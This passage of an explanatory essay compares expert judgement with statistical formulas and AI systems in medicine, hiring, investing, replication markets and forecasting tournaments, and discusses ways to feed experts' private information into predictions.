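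The researchers then changed GPT-5's instructions to try to make its errors less like people's. They asked it, for example, to predict and correct people's mistakes, to argue against the obvious answer, or to reason differently from the explanations people had given. Most of these instructions barely changed the correlation. Asking for contrarian reasoning lowered it the most. On ForecastBench the correlation fell to .498, but combining GPT-5's forecasts with people's reduced the error only from 0.154 to 0.153. On the survey experiments the correlation fell to −.338, and the combination reduced the error by about 6%, even though GPT-5's own predictions had become less accurate.

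## How can an expert's private information be put into the prediction?

An organisation can ask experts what they have noticed and use a formula to combine it with a model's prediction, rather than show experts the prediction and hope that they weigh it sensibly against their own judgement. This requires experts who can state what they know in a form the formula can use, and enough past cases to show how much it should count.

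### Experts observe and a formula combines

The classic example is the biopsy study mentioned earlier, Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. Pathologists rated each slide on nine features they considered relevant to the disease's severity, and also gave it an overall rating. The overall ratings had almost no relation to survival, but the predictions of a formula that combined the nine ratings had a modest but significant relation to it, according to Dawes and colleagues. *Clinstix*, a set of university lecture notes (Vrieze, 2016), reports that all 193 patients died of the disease, so Einhorn knew how long each of them had survived.

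The comparison may be a little unfair to the pathologists. They rated severity, not months of survival, and they could call a disease severe because of how it looked in the tissue. But if their idea of severity had little to do with how soon patients died, the overall rating was still a poor guide to patients' outcomes.

The size of the formula's success is also uncertain. Einhorn developed the formulas first and then validated them, which guards against weights that fit only by chance. But Dawes estimated that reliable weights need 15 to 20 patients per feature, so nine features need 135 to 180 patients, which would leave at most 58 for the test. With 58 patients, chance can easily move a correlation by .25 in either direction. Testing on more patients would have left fewer for setting the weights, making the weights less reliable.

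Dawes and colleagues recommend doing the same with almost anything an expert thinks is important, even how much an interviewer liked the person. If the interviewer records that impression as a number, researchers can test whether it predicts anything. If it doesn't, the formula will give it a weight near zero, whereas an expert who overruled the formula because of it would let it decide the prediction.

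An expert may also believe the formula has gone out of date. Suppose a parole officer thinks a new drug has changed who reoffends. Dawes and colleagues suggest adding a variable that records whether each case came before or after the change, and letting the other variables' weights differ between the two periods. If the officer is right, the new weights will predict later cases better than the old ones.

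All of this requires somebody to decide in advance what to record. A form can list nine features of a slide, but it can't list every event that might affect next month's sales.

### Asking how far the model should move

To include a manager's private information, a company would normally ask the manager for a sales forecast and feed it to the algorithm. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, propose instead asking how much the algorithm should change its forecast because of information that the manager has and the algorithm does not use. The algorithm treats the answer as one more input, so the manager does not decide the final forecast.

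In the earlier example, the outcome was X + U + e, and the expert's forecast contained noise with a variance of 3. Giving that forecast its best weight of a quarter lowered the error from 2 to 1.75. But some of the noise presumably came from the expert's attempt to work out X, which the model already knew. Suppose that the same expert reports U alone, with noise of variance 0.5. The best weight on the report is then:

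w = 1 / (1 + 0.5) = ⅔

The error is (⅓)² × 1 from the part of U that the prediction still misses, plus (⅔)² × 0.5 from noise, plus 1 from e, or about 1.33 in total. The expert knows no more than before, but the improvement over the model alone rises from 0.25 to 0.67. Adding the whole report to the model's prediction, without weighting, would give an error of 1.5, which is worse than 1.33 but still better than the original forecast.

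The reason becomes clearer if we divide the expert's noise into two parts. Let A be the variance of the noise that arises when the expert uses data the model also has, and B the variance of the noise in judging the private information. If the two are unrelated and each answer gets its best weight, the errors are:

Using the expert's forecast: 1 + (A + B) / (1 + A + B)

Using the expert's adjustment: 1 + B / (1 + B)

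| A (noise from shared data) | B (noise from private information) | Error using the forecast | Error using the adjustment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.33 | 0.17 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.33 | 0.42 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.83 | 1.71 | 0.12 |

An expert with no noise does equally well with either question, because the model can subtract X from the forecast and recover U exactly. The advantage of asking for the adjustment grows with A and shrinks as B grows. Ibrahim and colleagues proved these results for their simplified models of forecasters, then found support in controlled experiments with students and with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. These participants weren't professionals, who might find it harder to separate their private information from everything else they know about a case.

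The manager also has to know what the algorithm already uses. A manager who always adds something for a promotion that is already in the data does little lasting harm, because a formula fitted to both the promotion and the adjustment can subtract the excess. If the manager does this only sometimes, the formula can't separate the adjustments that count the promotion twice from those that don't, and the error adds noise to the prediction.

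Sometimes there is no model, only a group of experts who share much of their information. Averaging their forecasts reduces their separate errors but not the errors that come from what they share. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) deals with this by also asking each expert to guess the average of the others' forecasts. Suppose that public information points to 50, while the experts' private information averages 70. If each expert gives the two equal weight, their forecasts average 60. But each expects the others' private information to point to only about 60, and so guesses that their forecasts average about 55. Because the actual average is higher than the experts guessed, the private information points higher than the public information, and the final forecast should be above 60. In all the settings considered, the method had a smaller squared error than the simple average.

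### Starting from the experts' view of the present

Economic forecasters often have to predict the future before they have reliable figures for the present. A model's forecast for next year starts from its estimate of the current quarter, and experts may have a much better estimate. The Federal Reserve's staff prepare a forecast before each meeting of its interest-rate committee, in a document long known as the Greenbook. They reproduce parts of the official statisticians' calculations to estimate figures that have not yet been published, and they can allow for temporary events such as dock strikes and hurricanes.

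The economist Christopher Sims suggested that this close reading of the present might explain why the staff's forecasts were so good. Faust and Wright (2007), in *Comparing Greenbook and Reduced Form Forecasts using a Large Realtime Dataset*, tested the idea on 145 Greenbooks from 1980 to 2000, using an average of 67 economic series as they stood when the staff made each forecast. They first ran ten statistical methods on data through the previous quarter. They then reran the methods with the staff's estimate of the current quarter added as if it were data, and also tried adding the staff's forecasts for up to three quarters ahead.

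The staff estimated economic growth in the current quarter much better than the models did. Once the models started from the staff's estimate, the staff had no advantage in predicting later quarters, and a simple model that used only past growth rates did about as well as any other method. Most of what the staff knew about growth could therefore be put into a model as a single number. But even models that started from older data predicted later quarters about as well as the staff did, so that number was useful mainly for describing the current quarter.

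For inflation, by contrast, the staff's typical error was 10% to 40% smaller than the models', and the staff were usually still more accurate when the models used the staff's own forecasts for the next three quarters. A weighted average of many small models came closest to the staff's accuracy, and the remaining difference was sometimes small enough to be due to chance. Most of the statistical methods predicted too much inflation at longer horizons, but correcting for this did not remove the staff's advantage. Faust and Wright could not say whether the staff had more information or used it better.

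*Forecasting Inflation* (2013), a later study by the same two economists, suggests that a second number may help. It drew a smooth path from professional forecasters' estimate of current inflation to their long-run forecast. This path was about as accurate as the forecasters' own predictions for the quarters in between, and at least as accurate as the statistical models. The formula therefore needed experts only for the two endpoints.

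An expert's advantage can also fade. Chudik and Martínez García, in *Fed’s forecasting edge ebbed prepandemic, persisted in downside inflation surprises*, compared 318 Federal Reserve staff forecasts of consumer price inflation from 1980 to 2019 with the average forecasts of private economists. The staff did better in the early years, but the private forecasters generally did better from the early 2000s. Over the whole period, the mean squared error was 1.63 for the staff, 1.58 for the private forecasters and 1.54 for a simple average of the two. These figures imply that the staff's and private forecasters' errors had a correlation of about .92, so each forecast added little to the other. A weight for the staff forecasts estimated in the 1980s would have given them too much influence twenty years later.

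Formulas can also correct for experts' habits. Professional forecasters in the United States are slow to revise their predictions of inflation, especially for more distant quarters. *Beating the “pros” with a semi-structural model of their own inflation forecasts*, a Bank of Canada paper, measures this slowness and adjusts for it. In tests that imitated real-time forecasting, the adjusted predictions of current inflation had half the mean squared error of the forecasters' average prediction. Like Einhorn's pathologists, the forecasters had provided information that they hadn't fully taken into account themselves.

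### Passing selected cases to a person

Another approach uses experts only for the cases where they are likely to help. The division of X-rays between radiologists and an AI system worked this way. In learned deferral, a program learns from past cases which new ones to handle itself and which to pass to a person. Alur and colleagues describe this as a popular way of adding human judgement to algorithmic predictions, and cite papers on it from 2018 onwards.

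Suppose that a hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 800 have routine records and 200 have complicated ones. The model is right about 95% of the routine patients and 60% of the complicated ones. The doctor is right about 90% and 75%. The model alone gets 880 patients right and the doctor alone gets 870, but giving the doctor only the complicated patients gets 910 right. More generally, the program should pass on a case with recorded inputs X if:

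P(the person is right, given X) − cost of asking > P(the model is right, given X)

The penalty for consulting a doctor is on the same scale as accuracy, so a hospital that would accept 50 more mistakes in 1,000 cases to avoid consulting a doctor about all of them would set it at 0.05. Some systems also train the predictor to complement a particular model of how the person decides. Training can then favor accuracy on the cases the predictor will keep, even if this makes it worse on the ones it will pass on.

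The program therefore needs a measure of how accurate the person is on each kind of case, not just overall. This requires past cases that record both the person's decision and the true outcome. If a doctor was right about 75 out of 100 complicated patients, their real accuracy could plausibly be from 66% to 83%. A new doctor has no record, and an experienced one may do better or worse when every patient is difficult. In a court, selective labels would hide many of the outcomes.

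Since the program uses only the recorded inputs to decide which cases to send to an expert, it can't detect a broken leg that nobody has recorded. It can learn only which kinds of case experts tend to know something extra about. At the hospitals that treated patients with internal bleeding, for example, doctors' decisions helped predict outcomes among patients with the same risk score. This was true of many high-risk patients and of those just above and below the cutoff for going home, so a program could reasonably send these cases to doctors. But a patient with an unusual problem that doesn't show in the record might never reach a doctor, unless a nurse or the patient could ask for one.

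Deferral can also lose useful information, because a doctor who decides alone doesn't use patterns that only the model captures. A formula that takes the doctor's opinion as an input can combine it with those patterns.

Dawes tried a simple way of selecting cases at the University of Oregon's psychology department in the 1970s. Using only grades and test scores, the department could have screened out 55% of the applicants its admissions committee had considered and rejected, without ruling out anyone it had accepted. The next year, Dawes told the other members that they would see only applicants who had passed this screening. But he secretly included some who had failed it and seemed to have strengths that their grades and scores didn't show. His colleagues didn't notice, and rated none of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission.

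Dawes and colleagues explain that for each of these applicants, another had comparable strengths and better scores. The screening saved the committee a lot of reading without changing whom it would admit. This result doesn't show that the rejected applicants would have done badly, especially since the committee's ratings poorly predicted how students turned out.

### What experts lose as suppliers of data

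Recording observations takes time. Einhorn's pathologists had to make nine ratings for each slide, although a single overall rating would have been quicker. Asking for adjustments can take less time, because an expert who knows nothing extra can answer zero, but somebody still has to look at the case to find out whether there is anything to add.

Experts may also distort their reports. If a manager knows that the formula gives their adjustment a weight of two thirds and wants the forecast to rise by 20 units, they can report 30. If the manager always exaggerates by half, refitting the formula corrects for this by lowering the weight to four ninths, but refitting can't correct for a manager who exaggerates only when defending a sales target.

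One answer is to pay experts for accuracy with a proper scoring rule, which gives people their best expected score when they report what they believe. Wu (2025) uses such rules to study how trustworthy AI systems are. Under the Brier score, for example, someone who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.25 for reporting 90%. A company could score an expert's adjustment by adding it to the model's prediction and squaring the difference from actual sales. This works only if the expert cares more about the score than about what the forecast leads to, and a manager whose bonus depends on beating the forecast may not. Scoring also requires an outcome, which a court doesn't have for a defendant it has detained.

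Rare facts are a problem for any formula that needs a separate weight for each kind of observation, because even a large database may contain only a few broken legs and no examples of the next unusual event. Asking the expert to adjust the prediction avoids much of this problem. The expert judges how much the particular fact matters, and the data are needed only to estimate how much weight the expert's adjustments should get in general.

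However, a single weight would treat a broken leg and a vague feeling alike. If experts gave their reasons, the formula could give checkable facts more weight than impressions. With only a few categories of reasons, there might be enough past cases to estimate a weight for each.

Loss of skill is the hardest drawback to measure. Recht lists the erosion of expertise among the shortcomings of algorithmic systems, along with decision fatigue and the loss of discretion. A pathologist who spends years filling in nine boxes may become worse at noticing what they leave out, and then nobody will suggest adding a tenth box. Meehl was more hopeful and thought that handing routine predictions to a formula could improve care and simplify clinicians' work.

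Experts may also resist a system that gives them no say. *Human judgment*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, describes laboratory experiments in which people were more likely to accept a program's forecast if they had chosen the model from several alternatives. Letting experts choose what to record, as Einhorn's pathologists did, might have a similar effect. A hospital could also ask its pathologists to predict survival for a small random sample of patients and later tell them what happened. This would give them some continued practice at prediction and let the hospital check whether they had begun to notice something the formula still lacked.

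## Can AI evaluators obtain the information that experts had to themselves?

Experts need time to record their observations for a formula. An AI system that can read the notes, look at the scan or question the person might collect much of the same information itself. Any information the system can take in and use is no longer private to the expert.

AI systems can now get some of the five kinds of private information much more easily than others. A language model can account for a rare fact, such as a broken leg, without a record of similar cases, because it has learned from ordinary text how a broken leg affects people's plans. But someone still has to tell the model about the injury, and it may then adjust the forecast by the wrong amount.

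News also reaches models sooner. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes one of the company's 2026 models, which can do research online, update customer records, organise a calendar and draft summaries in a user's email. If an employer emails the parole office to say that a parolee's job offer has fallen through, a system with access to the inbox could use that at once, but if the employer phones, only the officer knows until they write it down.

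An AI system that can ask questions could collect common facts that nobody recorded, and AI systems now interview job applicants and take patients' histories. Impressions that experts can't put into words are harder to obtain. A model can receive the same scan or voice recording as a person, but no file contains the feel of a patient's abdomen. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) write in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* that clinicians routinely use sights and sounds, such as how distressed a patient seems, and that existing studies suggest models reason less well about these than about text.

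The legal and privacy reasons for leaving some facts out still apply to better models, but those facts become harder to leave out. Even if a designer removes the gender field from a form, a model that reads the case notes will probably find the person's gender in the pronouns.

### Many fixed facts or a few chosen ones

People often object that an algorithm considers the same things about everyone, whereas a person can find out what is unusual about them. Iakovlev and Liang (2024), in *The Value of Context*, built a mathematical model of this difference. Each person has n yes-or-no facts, and the outcome y depends on them through some function f:

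y = f(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

In Iakovlev and Liang's model, both evaluators receive a few standard facts, such as a patient's symptoms and test results. The algorithm also receives a large share of the remaining facts, the same ones for everybody. The human learns a smaller share but can learn different facts about each person. Both then make the best possible estimate from what they have, so this human judges without noise and never misuses a fact. Iakovlev and Liang also assume that the conversation happens to bring out whichever facts serve the person best. They define the value of context as how much better off the person is in that case than with an evaluator who has only the standard facts.

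Context can matter a great deal. Dizziness, for example, means something different in a patient who is fasting. But a patient choosing between a doctor and an algorithm may not know which of their many other characteristics matter, or in which direction. Iakovlev and Liang prove that, for such a patient, the expected value of context shrinks towards zero as the number of characteristics grows.

Suppose there are 14 yes-or-no facts about a patient, none of them standard, which makes 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible combinations. A coin toss for each combination decided whether people with it are ill. Both evaluators know the result of every toss, but the patient doesn't.

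An algorithm that receives 12 of the 14 facts has only four possible combinations left for the patient, and its estimate is the share of those four that lead to illness. A doctor who learns one fact still has 8,192 combinations left. About half of those lead to illness whichever fact the doctor learns, so even the most helpful fact typically moves the estimate by less than one percentage point. The mean squared error is about 0.19 for the algorithm and almost exactly 0.25 for the doctor, who does hardly better than forecasting 50% for everyone.

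As the total number of facts grows, each fact that the doctor doesn't learn doubles the number of combinations the estimate has to average over. This outweighs the benefit of having more facts to choose from. If the doctor learns 10% of the facts and the algorithm receives 90%, someone who wants an accurate evaluation should choose the algorithm once there are at least 14 facts, under fairly mild conditions on that person's preferences.

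The result depends on the patient not knowing which facts matter. If the patient knows that the illness depends on just one of the 14 facts, and which one, they can tell the doctor, whose error falls to zero. The algorithm also makes no error if that fact is among its 12 inputs, but otherwise it can do no better than predict 50%, which gives an error of 0.25. If its two missing facts are chosen at random, its error is 0.25 × 2/14 on average, or about 0.04, so the doctor is now the better choice.

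Iakovlev and Liang give the example of a patient who lived near Chernobyl during the 1986 nuclear disaster and knows that this raises the risk of thyroid disease. Meehl's broken leg is another fact whose effect everyone knows. They conclude that a human evaluator is more likely to have the advantage when a few facts carry most of the information and a conversation can cover them all, and an algorithm when the information is spread thinly over many facts. The advantage can shift within the same task. For instance, a human evaluator's chances improve if researchers work out which few features of a medical image matter.

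The human's advantage lasts only while the algorithm cannot receive the important facts. In one extension of the model, the evaluator already has every fact whose effect the person knows, and the expected value of any further context is again zero. If a patient can type "I lived near Chernobyl" into a box that the algorithm reads, the main reason for preferring the doctor disappears.

In this model, a risk-averse worker whose wage will equal the evaluation should prefer a human evaluator to an AI. The human learns less about the worker, so the estimate stays closer to the average and the wage is more predictable. The worker prefers the human because the human has less information, which is no reason to think that people judge better.

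The model leaves out two features of real experts. Their judgments are noisy, which would strengthen the case for the algorithm, and they may learn things that the algorithm can never receive, which would weaken it. The assumption of ignorance is also a strong one for medicine, where doctors know why they ask most of their questions. The result is best read as a warning about hoping that a longer conversation will turn up something decisive after those questions have been asked.

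In 2024, Iakovlev and Liang took their result to mean that someone who wants accuracy should prefer an algorithm trained on many facts to a conversation with ChatGPT that reveals only a few. By late 2026, people don't always have to choose, because a system can read the whole record and then ask about anything unusual. This gives it an advantage over a human evaluator who can only hold the conversation.

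### Physicians and language models with the same records

In the best-known comparison in medicine, the AI and the physicians worked from the same text. Brodeur and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1, a language model from late 2024, on 76 patients from the emergency department of a Boston teaching hospital. The model and two experienced specialists in internal medicine each listed up to five possible diagnoses at three stages of every patient's visit. Two other physicians scored the lists without being told which came from the model, and they could almost never tell. The table shows the share of lists that contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

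| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival, when a nurse decides how urgent the case is | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The differences were statistically significant at the first two stages. At admission, when the record was fullest, the model was right in 62 cases and the better physician in 60.

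*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, describes what each side received. The two physicians never met the patients, so the comparison excluded anything they might have noticed at the bedside. But the text included observations from clinicians who had met the patients. At the first stage, it contained the nurse's note and vital signs, and later the emergency doctor's physical examination and reasoning. By admission, both sides could read what the treating doctors thought was wrong.

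So people collected the information, and the study tested whether the model or the physicians combined it better. The evidence that the model did is good, although the comparison included only two physicians, neither of them an emergency specialist. The study didn't test whether the model would have beaten the doctors who examined these patients, or how well it would have done without their notes. It included only patients ill enough for the hospital to admit. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the computer scientist Gustavo Carneiro stressed that the task was to offer a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time or manage a patient.

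A study at a Chinese hospital found a similar gap with less experienced doctors. *Performance evaluation of large language models* compared five models with 15 junior emergency physicians on 154 anonymised cases from early 2025. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, gave the right main diagnosis in 90.0% of cases, against 77.5% for the physicians. The study was also retrospective, so it tested diagnosis from case information rather than from meeting the patient.

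Noise probably explains some of the physicians' losses. In another of Brodeur and colleagues' experiments, 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants estimated the probability of a disease before and after a test result. Their answers to the same question varied much more than the models' repeated answers did. Doctors also gained little from having a model to consult, just as the radiologists gained little from seeing an AI's predictions. On six difficult diagnostic cases, the median score was 74% for doctors with ordinary reference material, 76% for doctors who could also use GPT-4, and 92% for GPT-4 alone.

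There is less evidence on models that collect the information themselves. In a small trial with walk-in emergency patients, *ChatGPT-4 versus emergency physicians for walk-in ED patients* (2026) found that the model captured a structured history well and agreed moderately well with the clinicians' diagnoses. The model also leaned towards admitting patients and ordering more tests. This may come from its cutoff for admission and testing, which a hospital could change, so a longer history wouldn't necessarily correct it.

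### AI interviewers and human recruiters

Hiring offers a much larger test of whether AI can collect information from people. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel worked with a recruitment firm to randomly assign 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an AI voice agent, or their choice of the two. The jobs were entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025).

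The AI only conducted interviews. In all three groups, human recruiters evaluated the interviews and decided whom to hire, using the applicant's performance in the interview and on a standardised test. Dawes recommended the reverse arrangement, in which experts make the observations and a formula combines them. In a July 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel describe the AI agents as "information-collection technologies".

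Across all applicants, AI interviews raised job offers by 12%, the number of people who started work by 18%, and the number still employed after 30 days by 17%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). Professional recruiters had expected the AI interviews to do worse. Because the last two increases are nearly equal, people hired after an AI interview were about as likely to stay for 30 days as people hired after a human one.

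If recruiters had merely become more lenient, we might expect the extra employees to leave sooner or be dismissed more often. There is no sign in the retention figures that they left sooner, and Empiricrafting's *Can an AI Interview You Better Than a Human?* reports no significant difference in dismissals. This fits the idea that the AI interviews gave recruiters better evidence about people they would otherwise have turned down. But applicants could also book an AI interview sooner, so the firm may have kept some good candidates by reaching them before they lost interest. Thirty days is also a short time to track retention, which is only a rough measure of job performance.

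Collecting information through AI interviews had drawbacks. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that technical faults disrupted about 7% of the interviews and that recruiters took about twice as long to review the notes from them. Even so, nearly four in five applicants who had a choice picked the AI.

The experiment weakens the claim that only a person can obtain information that an application form misses, at least for jobs like these. It does not settle whether recruiters should keep making the hiring decision. Earlier studies of hiring suggest that a formula would combine the interview and test results better than recruiters do. Some employers already have algorithms assess the answers as well. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) describe this practice as widespread and are studying it in their own field experiment.

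### New ventures

Investors often say they rely on judgement that no formula could capture. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested this kind of judgement on 30 American technology projects raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. All the projects began after the language models' training data ended and were still raising money when the evaluators made their predictions, so nobody could have known the results.

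The models compared every pair of projects in both orders, 870 comparisons in all, and predicted which would raise more. A group of 346 managers made the same kind of comparison from the same information. Three investors with MBAs ranked all 30 projects under supervision, without access to technology. Csaszar and colleagues then compared each predicted ranking with the ranking by amount raised. The human rankings correlated with it at between 0.04 and 0.45. Several models exceeded 0.60, and the best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.74. It put about 79% of the pairs in the right order, compared with roughly 60% for the best human forecaster.

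With only 30 projects, a correlation of 0.74 could plausibly reflect a true value anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.87. Choosing the best of many models after seeing the results also overstates that model's accuracy. Still, several models were well ahead of every human evaluator, so luck with one model can't explain the gap.

Combining people's rankings with the models' didn't beat the best model. We should expect this, because the people in this tournament had no private information. They could have helped only by making different mistakes from the model's, and their mistakes were large. As in the older studies, the model predicted better than people when both had the same facts.

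Crowdfunding may also suit a model unusually well. Most backers decide from the project's public description, so the evaluators had much of the information that determined the outcome. An investor in a private company can meet the founders, call their customers and take the product apart. A model could receive a report of what the investor learned, but someone would have to gather that information first.

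### Which scientific findings hold up

In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026), researchers judging other people's findings had more information than the AI. The task was to predict whether 30 published social science claims would hold up when another team repeated the study. The predictions came from markets in which traders bought contracts that paid out if a claim replicated, or contracts that paid out if it didn't. The final price served as the estimated probability.

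The 97 human traders were academics and other researchers from the relevant fields, who received the full papers two days in advance. The AI traders were simple programs trained on 402 earlier replications. They received 41 features of each paper, including its statistical results, facts about its authors and measures of the journal's standing. Only the human traders could use the rest of the paper, for example to judge whether the experiment made sense.

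Three of the six fields had markets for people alone, for programs alone, and for both together. These covered 15 claims, eight of which replicated. In the table, a market counts as correct on a claim if its final price was on the right side of 50%. The error is the average gap between the price and the outcome, which is 1 for a replication and 0 for a failure.

| Traders | Claims called correctly, out of 15 | Average error |
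|---|---|---|
| Programs | 8 | 0.48 |
| People | 9 | 0.44 |
| Both | 7 | 0.45 |

None of the markets did well, since pricing every claim at 50% would have given an average error of 0.50. The programs predicted that all 30 claims would replicate, so they were right about the 17 that did. The mixed markets got 16 right. Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that mixed markets matched or beat the programs in most fields. This is true of the average errors, but the differences are small and each field had only five claims.

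People's prices did carry some information. Given one claim that replicated and one that failed, the human market priced the replicated claim higher about 66% of the time, compared with 60% for the programs. With 15 claims, chance could easily produce that difference. Having people and programs trade together could also hide what the people knew. For one psychology claim, people trading alone put the chance of replication at 17%, and the programs put it at 71%. The mixed market settled on 57%, and the claim failed to replicate.

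The markets ran in 2023, and people's information advantage has become much less secure since then, because a current language model can read the whole paper instead of just 41 features of it. This study didn't test whether reading the whole paper would help a model predict replications better.

### When a model judges its own work

Having the information doesn't guarantee a fair judgement of it. The research group Epoch AI has tried to automate parts of its own work, using tasks that require models to gather context and use tools as its staff do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the best models met about two-thirds of the group's standards on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six recent models reached the level Epoch expects of an employee on any task. The models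 also preferred their own output to better human work.

More information can't correct a model's preference for its own writing. A model that compares its own draft with a person's already has both texts in full, so the fault lies in how it weighs them. People may also favour their own work, but a manager can usually have somebody else review it. A second copy of the same model may have the same preference, so a second review from it is a weak check.

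An organisation could measure the bias by having people grade a sample of the same work without knowing who or what produced it. If the model always gave its own work a few extra points, a formula could subtract them, but only if the organisation knew which work came from the model. An employer who uses a language model to screen applications often can't tell which applicants used the same model to write theirs.

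## Can AI systems replace expert forecasters?

In a forecasting tournament, the organisers ask precise questions with deadlines, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver this quarter. Forecasters answer with probabilities, and the organisers use a scoring rule to compare these with what happened, so nobody has to rely on a model's assessment of its own work. In 2026 the best AI systems scored about as well as the best people.

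The psychologist Philip Tetlock started this kind of testing in the 1980s by collecting experts' political and economic predictions and waiting for the outcomes. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the experts did barely better than chance. Tetlock later identified a small group of people who forecast much better than others and called them superforecasters.

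Forecasting tournaments mostly test skill with public information. The questions have to interest many people and have answers that anyone can check, so most of the useful evidence is public too. A participant may have inside knowledge about one question, but hardly anyone has it about questions as varied as car deliveries, an Ethiopian election and the price of petrol. Forecasters do well by finding the relevant facts, weighing them sensibly and avoiding noise. A good tournament record is therefore little evidence of how an outsider's forecast of a negotiation would compare with that of a diplomat taking part in it.

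Most AI forecasters are ordinary language models inside a program that organises their research. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked one made by the company FutureSearch how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and gave a probability of 7%. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. All three could be making the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

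### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs ForecastBench, a continuing contest with 500 questions in each round. A program generates half of them from regularly updated data, such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and forecasting websites, where people estimate how likely events are.

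The contest's index is 100 × (1 − √mean squared error), adjusted for how hard the questions were. A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always says 50% scores 50. According to Harford, in the autumn of 2026 superforecasters scored 68.9, the best AI system 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and ordinary language models a little over 61. The first two scores correspond to a mean squared error of about 0.097, and ordinary people's score to about 0.138.

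The claim that AI had caught up comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July. The leading AI system, from Cassi AI, was slightly less accurate than the superforecasters overall. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the superforecasters' favour about 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was around 15%, which is also too high to rule out equal accuracy.

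*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the contest's data, reports that the human forecasts in this comparison came from only 39 superforecasters, who made them once, in July 2024. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions and 521 of their dataset questions had answers. The AI systems answered different, later questions, so the institute has to account for differences in question difficulty.

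For market questions it does this by subtracting the market's own squared error from the forecaster's. A negative result means that the forecaster beat the market price. To turn this into an index score, the institute adds back the market's average error over all questions, which was 0.0769 in August:

Score = 100 × (1 − √(0.0769 + forecaster's error − market's error))

| Forecaster | Forecaster's error minus market's error | Score on market questions |
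|---|---|---|
| Cassi AI's system | −0.0220 | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters | −0.0173 | 75.6 |
| Someone who copies the market price on the day forecasts are due | 0 | 72.3 |
| Someone who copies the older price shown with the question | +0.0076 | 70.9 |

The institute announced that an AI system had ranked above superforecasters on market questions for the first time. But the AI system's lead over superforecasters was 0.0047, with a margin of error of roughly 0.024 either way, based on the intervals Dominus gives. That margin is larger than either side's lead over the market. The institute itself says the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

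Both sides saw a ten-day-old market price when forecasting. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market. The comparison was a little harsh, because it used a newer price that none of them had seen. After correction for the number of tests, no entry clearly beat the market, although Cassi and the superforecasters came close.

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the institute's claim. It argued that the superforecasters in 2024 had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise often. It cited a randomised trial in which teams consistently beat individuals, so the 2024 scores probably understate what a team of superforecasters could do.

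It also doubted that the market questions needed much judgement. One was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which a forecaster can largely answer from sports statistics. It noted that an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of .994 with the market prices it was shown, which suggests that the model mostly repeated them. But superforecasters relied on the prices too, and one wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right.

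The institute planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in autumn 2026. That would remove the two-year gap, though Good Judgment expects the other problems to remain.

### Professionals against bots

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. It hires ten professionals with excellent records on the site and compares them with the ten best bots. It chooses those ten by ranking all the bots on a separate set of questions that the professionals don't answer, so a bot can't make the team by getting lucky on the questions used in the comparison.

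Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts. The score for the question is:

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for what happened)

Suppose the bots give an event a 70% chance and the professionals give it 80%. If the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.70/0.80), or about −13. If it doesn't, they score 100 × ln(0.30/0.20), or about +41. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. The last column below converts each season's average score into probabilities.

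| Season | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval | If professionals gave the actual outcome 60%, bots gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 54% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 55% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 50% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.5 to 6 | 59.8% |

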